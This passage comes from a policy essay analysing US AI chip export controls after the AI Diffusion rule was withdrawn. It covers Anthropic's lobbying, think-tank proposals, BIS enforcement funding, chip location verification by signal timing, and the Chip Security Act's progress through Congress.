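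The rule's export caps and its domestic minimum for American cloud companies were supposed to prevent this. Whether they would have worked depends on what is in shortest supply. If it is chips, every chip kept out of a Gulf data center is available to an American one, but if it is American electricity, export caps leave some chips unused because there isn't enough power to run them.

In its March submission, Anthropic projected that training one leading model would take about five gigawatts of electricity by 2027 and asked for 50 gigawatts of new capacity for the industry by then. Without it, developers might have to move abroad or delay their research. Export limits would have blocked moves abroad without supplying any power, so this part of the argument supports faster permits for power plants and transmission lines better than it supports the caps. The comparison with solar panels is also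 loose, because an American company that builds in Malaysia still owns the data center.

Later events give the scarcity argument only limited support. Nobody enforced the caps, yet Anthropic's spending on compute grew very quickly. It is unclear how much more Anthropic would have bought, or at what price, if the caps had been enforced. In its 2026 paper, Anthropic described the supply of compute as "expanding rapidly" and noted that Google and Amazon were increasing production of their own chips. It also cited an analysis that put Huawei's output for 2026 at 4 percent of Nvidia's, measured in total processing performance. By then Anthropic wanted the government to promote exports of American AI hardware to keep Chinese suppliers from gaining a foothold abroad.

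### Did Anthropic have a commercial motive?

In its May 2025 reply, Nvidia also accused Anthropic of using policy to suppress competition, according to TechRepublic's *Lobsters, Prosthetics, AI Chips Smuggling … Oh My!*. A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *What the Trump-Anthropic fight reveals about US policy*, later attributed Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's support for AI regulation to a "rent-seeking desire" to keep out competitors. It accepted his worry about giving China sensitive technology as valid, but called his conclusion about chips "misdirected" because China would pursue AI supremacy anyway.

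Anthropic stood to gain from a cap on foreign purchases. It said a chip shortage was holding back American developers, and a cap would have left more chips for companies like Anthropic and fewer for competitors like DeepSeek. Nvidia had the opposite interest, since it wanted as many customers as possible. But if chips were as scarce as Anthropic said, Nvidia could have sold the chips affected by the cap to other buyers in the short run.

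In its 2026 paper, Anthropic gives a different motive. It says it fears that the Chinese government would use the most capable AI for repression and military power, and that a close race would push developers on both sides to skimp on safety. Amodei argued for export controls before the company filed its comment, even though this meant antagonizing an important supplier. None of this rules out self-interest, and the commercial motive is a good reason to check Anthropic's facts, as the Intel processors in the baby bump story show. But the motive doesn't affect the arithmetic of split orders.

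### Anthropic's position after May 2025

Anthropic kept arguing for export controls after the administration dropped the rule. When the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, Anthropic welcomed much of it but called strict export controls a crucial next step. But in January 2026, the government eased restrictions on selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. In an interview reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026), Amodei called this "crazy" and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

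By May 2026 the company's requests focused more on China. Anthropic wanted the government to stop chip smuggling, close Chinese companies' access to foreign data centers, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and spend more on enforcement. It also wanted Congress to make clear that distilling American models through fraudulent accounts is illegal. It thought these measures might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months for the United States and its allies. It did not ask for the return of country caps or tiers.

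In 2025 Anthropic mentioned remote access only among the conditions for high-risk countries. It gave the issue much more prominence a year later, citing a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centers, which US law did not prevent. BIS addressed this in its November 2026 rule.

Anthropic called the chip controls "incredibly successful" but acknowledged that Chinese models were only months behind. It said Chinese developers had kept up through smuggling, foreign data centers and distillation. That may be right, but it makes the claim of success hard to test, because Anthropic can credit the controls when Chinese developers lag and blame loopholes when they advance.

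In June 2026 the government issued an export control order barring all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order went well beyond anything in the AI Diffusion rule. Anthropic said it had to shut off both models for all customers to comply. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

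### Did BIS get the money?

The government has gone further on enforcement funding than on Anthropic's other requests, though Congress has moved more slowly than the administration. BIS had about $191 million in fiscal 2025. A House bill would have raised that to $303 million for fiscal 2026 (Export Compliance Daily, *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS*, 2025), but Congress settled on $235 million. The administration has requested $450 million for fiscal 2027 (Torres, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, 2026). In a letter to Congress, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged full approval of the request, citing billions of dollars' worth of chips smuggled through shell companies (ARI, 2026).

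Kessler told Congress that BIS's enforcement staff were "spread too thin" and had more cases than they could handle. He asked for $301 million for the enforcement unit, up from $122 million. The increase would raise the unit's positions from 299 to 669 and its officials stationed overseas from 25 to 65. He also said BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But the large settlements he named involved chipmaking equipment, design software and microelectronics, so the total is a poor guide to how well BIS polices AI chips.

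A Senate committee bill would give BIS $414.2 million, less than the administration wanted but 76 percent more than the year before, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Congress has not enacted it. ABC News' *House passes funding bill, avoiding shutdown ahead of midterm elections* (2026) reported that a stopgap law funds the government through December 11, 2026. Such laws normally hold agencies near the previous year's budget.

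## What did the think tanks and safety groups propose?

The think tanks wanted to change more of the rule than Anthropic did, and some of their proposals conflicted. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), published five days before the withdrawal, helps explain why. It describes the rule as a compromise between control over AI, promotion of American products, and leverage, or using chip exports to win concessions from other governments. These goals conflict because denying chips to almost everyone keeps control but loses customers, and selling freely leaves a government little to bargain with.

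Carnegie thought pursuing only one of these goals would be a mistake. If Washington restricted its allies too, American companies would lose access to electricity in countries such as Canada and Norway, and Japan and the Netherlands might stop cooperating on controls for chipmaking equipment. Repeal without a replacement would let smuggling continue. Negotiating separate deals with dozens of countries would overwhelm officials, since the Biden administration had needed months to help broker one agreement between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Carnegie therefore recommended keeping the tiers and changing which countries were in each.

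### Which countries should have received more chips?

Carnegie suggested moving the whole European Union, Iceland, Israel and Switzerland into Tier 1, because they posed little smuggling risk and were important markets for American cloud companies. It also wanted to raise India's cap and end the 7 percent limit on how much of its compute a cloud company could put in any one Tier 2 country. It suggested that Washington could tell other governments they might move up a tier, without fixing the terms in advance.

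In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a CSIS paper, Barath Harithas (2025) proposed a new "Tier 2A" for countries whose large investments in AI infrastructure were at risk. If they agreed to enforce export controls more strictly, they would get higher caps and faster approval of their companies as validated end users. Speed mattered because developers usually borrow heavily to build data centers and must make loan payments even while a building without chips earns nothing. Harithas expected many owners to lease their buildings to American cloud providers instead of waiting for approval.

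CNAS was more worried about countries that could overtake the United States in AI. Its comment on the rule, *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025), endorsed the main security aims and recommended cap-like limits for such countries, naming the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Both have plenty of energy and state money. Harithas cites plans by G42 and the data center company Khazna for 5 gigawatts of capacity across the Middle East. Investment on that scale might have qualified a country for more chips under Tier 2A, but CNAS saw it as a reason to keep the limits. Stricter enforcement against smuggling would not have addressed this concern, because a Gulf state could train a leading model on chips that never left its territory.

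IAPS's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* called for a "strong, streamlined successor" that would require every importing country, including allies, to uphold US export controls or face strict import limits. It noted that TSMC had reportedly made enough chip dies for Huawei to build a million Ascend 910C accelerators. Taiwan was in Tier 1, so the case supports IAPS's view that friendly countries need checks too. But strict conditions for allies would have reduced the goodwill that Carnegie hoped to gain by enlarging the favored group.

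Malaysia shows how hard it was to choose, because some of the business it stood to lose was what the rule's designers wanted to prevent. Harithas thought Malaysia would lose more than any other country, because its data center capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. But he also reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts, about 18 percent of the 2027 total.

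### The shrinking cap

Harithas also argued that the rule's limits were less generous than they looked, because faster chips would use them up sooner. He converted the limits into quantities of two later Nvidia chips, the B200 and the GB300, and estimated how many typical 2027 chips they would allow if performance doubled every 1.9 years.

| Limit | H100s | B200s | GB300s | Typical 2027 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
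| No-license threshold | 1,700 | 742 | 449 | 217 |
| Country cap | 50,000 | 21,988 | 13,193 | 6,373 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 319,874 | 140,666 | 84,400 | 40,773 |

In this conversion a GB300 counts as almost four H100s, so 13,193 GB300s could train the same model in about the same time as 50,000 H100s. A Tier 2 country would still have fallen behind the leaders. A country at the cap could do a training run of 10^26 operations in 59 days. If the largest runs grew fivefold each year, as Epoch AI had found for American labs, matching them would take almost ten months the next year and four years the year after that.

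BIS intended Tier 2 to stay behind, so this effect served the rule's purpose, even if it was also a flaw. Harithas proposed revising the limits every year to reassure Tier 2 countries that they would not keep falling further behind. BIS had already promised an annual review, but had not promised to raise the limits. The proposal would also have weakened the restriction, and whether that is acceptable depends on how dangerous one thinks it would be for a Tier 2 country to catch up.

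### How easy should small orders be?

CNAS wanted small quantities of chips to remain easy to export so that people around the world would build applications on American technology. Anthropic wanted a lower no-license threshold so that officials would review more orders. According to the White House fact sheet on the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders were below 1,700 advanced GPUs, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organizations. This supports CNAS's case, but if most of those orders were far below 1,700, officials could have lowered the threshold considerably without affecting many buyers.

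Carnegie thought that research and small-scale commercial use typically needed fewer chips than the rule allowed, and suggested a threshold of about 300 H100 equivalents that would double each year for three years. With a threshold of 300, a smuggler would have needed 167 unrelated companies to exceed the country cap within a year, compared with 30 under the actual rule. A buyer with one year's allowance would have needed two years and eight months to train a model using 10^25 operations.

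The doubling would have undone much of this. Over the first three years a smuggler would have needed only 24 companies, and by the fourth year the threshold would have been 2,400, well above the one Carnegie wanted to replace. Carnegie justified the increases by improvements in chip performance, but at the rate of improvement Harithas used, the threshold would have needed to rise only to about 900 by the fourth year. Carnegie's starting figure seems a reasonable compromise between CNAS and Anthropic, but the schedule was too generous.

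### Would Tier 2 countries have gone their own way?

Critics of the rule usually warned that countries would turn to China. Harithas was more worried about what he called a "Third Way". He expected Tier 2 governments to seek Tier 1 status first and use up their allocations, while the richer ones gradually invested in chips and software outside American control. Specialized chips for a few industrial tasks, or processors based on RISC-V, an open standard for chip design, might be good enough even if they didn't match Nvidia's best products. Supporters of the rule replied that few of these countries were serious contenders in AI. Harithas answered that forbidding a country to try is very different from telling it that it is unlikely to succeed.

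Harithas admitted that such an alternative would take years to develop, and that customers would find it costly to leave Nvidia's software and the American cloud companies. The prediction never got a proper test because nobody enforced the rule. He also thought it "more likely than not" that the Trump administration would embrace and expand the rule, because it suited an "America First" policy and would be useful in negotiations. That prediction failed within three months. Carnegie came closer in May, when it predicted a repeal followed by new controls on countries such as Malaysia and Thailand.

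Open models were part of the same worry. The rule exempted published weights, so a Tier 2 developer could avoid the license requirement by publishing its model. But Harithas thought such a developer would probably have to rent chips, and the cloud provider might refuse because it could not know before training whether the developer would publish the weights. He thought developers would then build on efficient Chinese open models like DeepSeek's. He proposed offering vetted Tier 2 researchers monitored access to compute at American universities, and certifying open models as trustworthy. Chinese developers later took the lead in open models without the rule in force, so the rule cannot have been the cause.

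The safety groups were more concerned about what the exemption would let through. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *ARI Applauds New AI Export Control Framework* welcomed the rule in the week of its release. Brad Carson, the group's president, compared sending advanced AI to countries that collaborate with China to sending them missile blueprints, and said there was still work to do on open models. Keeping open models from China would have required a different kind of law. Anyone can download published weights, so a government would have to restrict their publication, even at home.

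The Institute for Progress (2025), a think tank focused on innovation policy, took a middle position in its submission on the administration's AI Action Plan. It wanted prizes and free hosting for American open models, but thought models with dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity or biology should be kept secure. This distinction is sensible but would be hard to write into an export rule, because officials would have to test each model's capabilities instead of counting the operations used to train it.

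### Weights and rented chips

CNAS recommended keeping the controls on model weights, partly because they limited what foreign customers could do with rented chips. If the administration dropped the controls, CNAS wanted export licenses to require cloud providers to check the identity of customers who used enough compute to train a leading model. BIS did drop them, and its November 2026 rule is fairly close to this fallback. The rule applies to much smaller amounts of compute, but only to customers from China and other embargoed countries.

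IAPS called stolen weights a "compute shortcut" for adversaries and wanted better protection for important models stored abroad. The Institute for Progress was more concerned about data centers in the United States. It saw a market failure, because a developer that spent enough to keep out Chinese state hackers would risk falling behind competitors that spent less. It proposed "Special Compute Zones" where companies could build large data centers quickly in return for strong security commitments. The institute also warned that existing federal standards, including the FedRAMP High standard in the rule, did not fully protect AI infrastructure against the most sophisticated attackers.

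The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a safety group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, supported controls for a different reason. In its *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), MIRI expressed general support for the rule and discussed how it might contribute to a coordinated pause on dangerous AI development. It asked for changes to the compute allocations and to how the definition of controlled models depended on open-weight models. It also raised the problems of algorithmic progress and compute used outside the initial training run. MIRI filed the response on May 14, the day after BIS announced the rule's withdrawal, but wrote it to apply to export control policy in general.

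The connection to a pause is plausible, since governments could hardly enforce one without knowing who has large numbers of chips. But MIRI's aim is in tension with the rule's, because BIS wanted to preserve an American lead and a lasting pause would need China's cooperation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, later proposed a treaty that would halt dangerous advances and preserve access to current, safe applications. Export controls might give the United States something to offer when negotiating such a treaty, or they might convince China that the real purpose was to hold it back.

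### From caps to tracking

After the withdrawal, supporters of the rule emphasized enforcement more. In July 2025 CNAS described the caps as an unprecedented demonstration that the United States could control access to compute, but warned that "a heavily protectionist approach faces challenges", including smuggling, the shortage of power for American data centers, and nondemocratic countries with the money and energy to build their own. In 2026 Janet Egan and two CNAS colleagues wrote that chip production had become a binding constraint on the growth of AI compute. This gives some support to Anthropic's earlier claim that selling chips abroad would leave fewer for American developers.

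Harithas had already suggested automated systems that would show BIS in real time where exported computing power was and warn of possible diversion. IAPS wanted location verification. As Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress wrote in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export.

The most promising method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains how it works. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a message to the chip. The chip replies with a cryptographic signature, made with a key built into the hardware, which proves that this particular chip answered. The server measures how long the reply took, and the chip cannot be further away than

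maximum distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2.

Suppose a company reports that a chip is in Johor, the part of Malaysia next to Singapore. If the chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 750 kilometers, which rules out China. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would take at least 17 milliseconds at the speed of light, and longer in practice because signals travel more slowly in cables. A smuggler could make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but could not make it seem closer. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* found that developers could probably add this function cheaply through software alone. The method is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and IAPS considered it precise enough for export controls. It would work better with a central registry of chips.

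The costs look small compared with the price of the chips. IAPS estimated that the world would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared this method with inspections, inventory software and other kinds of tracking. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, said in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that only timed signals and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. Feldgoise still recommended inspections as a supplement and said the timing method had serious limitations.

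A slow reply might mean only that the network is slow, and a missing one that somebody has switched the chip off or disconnected it from the internet, so an inspector would have to find out why. The Institute for Progress warned that leading chips are very vulnerable to physical attacks, so a skilled smuggler might extract a chip's key and use it to reply from Malaysia while the chip runs in China. Doing this for thousands of chips would be laborious, but perhaps worth the effort to a government. Timing the replies also wouldn't detect rentals, because a chip in Johor that ByteDance uses over the internet would pass every check.

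Even so, BIS could approve more chip exports if it could track where the chips were. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues that without tracking, BIS has to choose between broad limits, which create demand for Chinese chips, and larger exports, which help smugglers. Tracking is a good answer to the smuggling problem in a country like Malaysia, but it does not address CNAS's concern about the Gulf states.

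### Where the legislation stands

In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require such checks. The first version gave companies 180 days to comply. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors charged the Supermicro co-founder. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips "to the maximum extent practicable". Commerce could choose timed signals, but it could also settle for periodic audits. Rehman, who has no legal training, reasonably argues that inspections should be unannounced, because a smuggler with notice can move the evidence.

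Industry groups oppose the bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked for confirmation.

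The security objection is more serious. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that mandatory tracking would give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. The timing method does not need a remote "kill switch" or access to a customer's data, so the risk depends heavily on how companies implement it. Foreign buyers may distrust it anyway. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* questions whether controls built into chips would preserve buyers' trust, and whether they can substitute for enforcement by institutions. They probably can't replace enforcement, since BIS staff would still have to investigate the chips that don't respond.

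In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks's website, reported that the bill was likely to go into the Senate version of the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Two related proposals would accompany it, including the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip measures for the first time on December 3. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) said his was the last approval lawmakers needed to attach three export control bills to the defense package. Congressional leaders expected to release the text within days, but neither chamber had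 voted on the final version.
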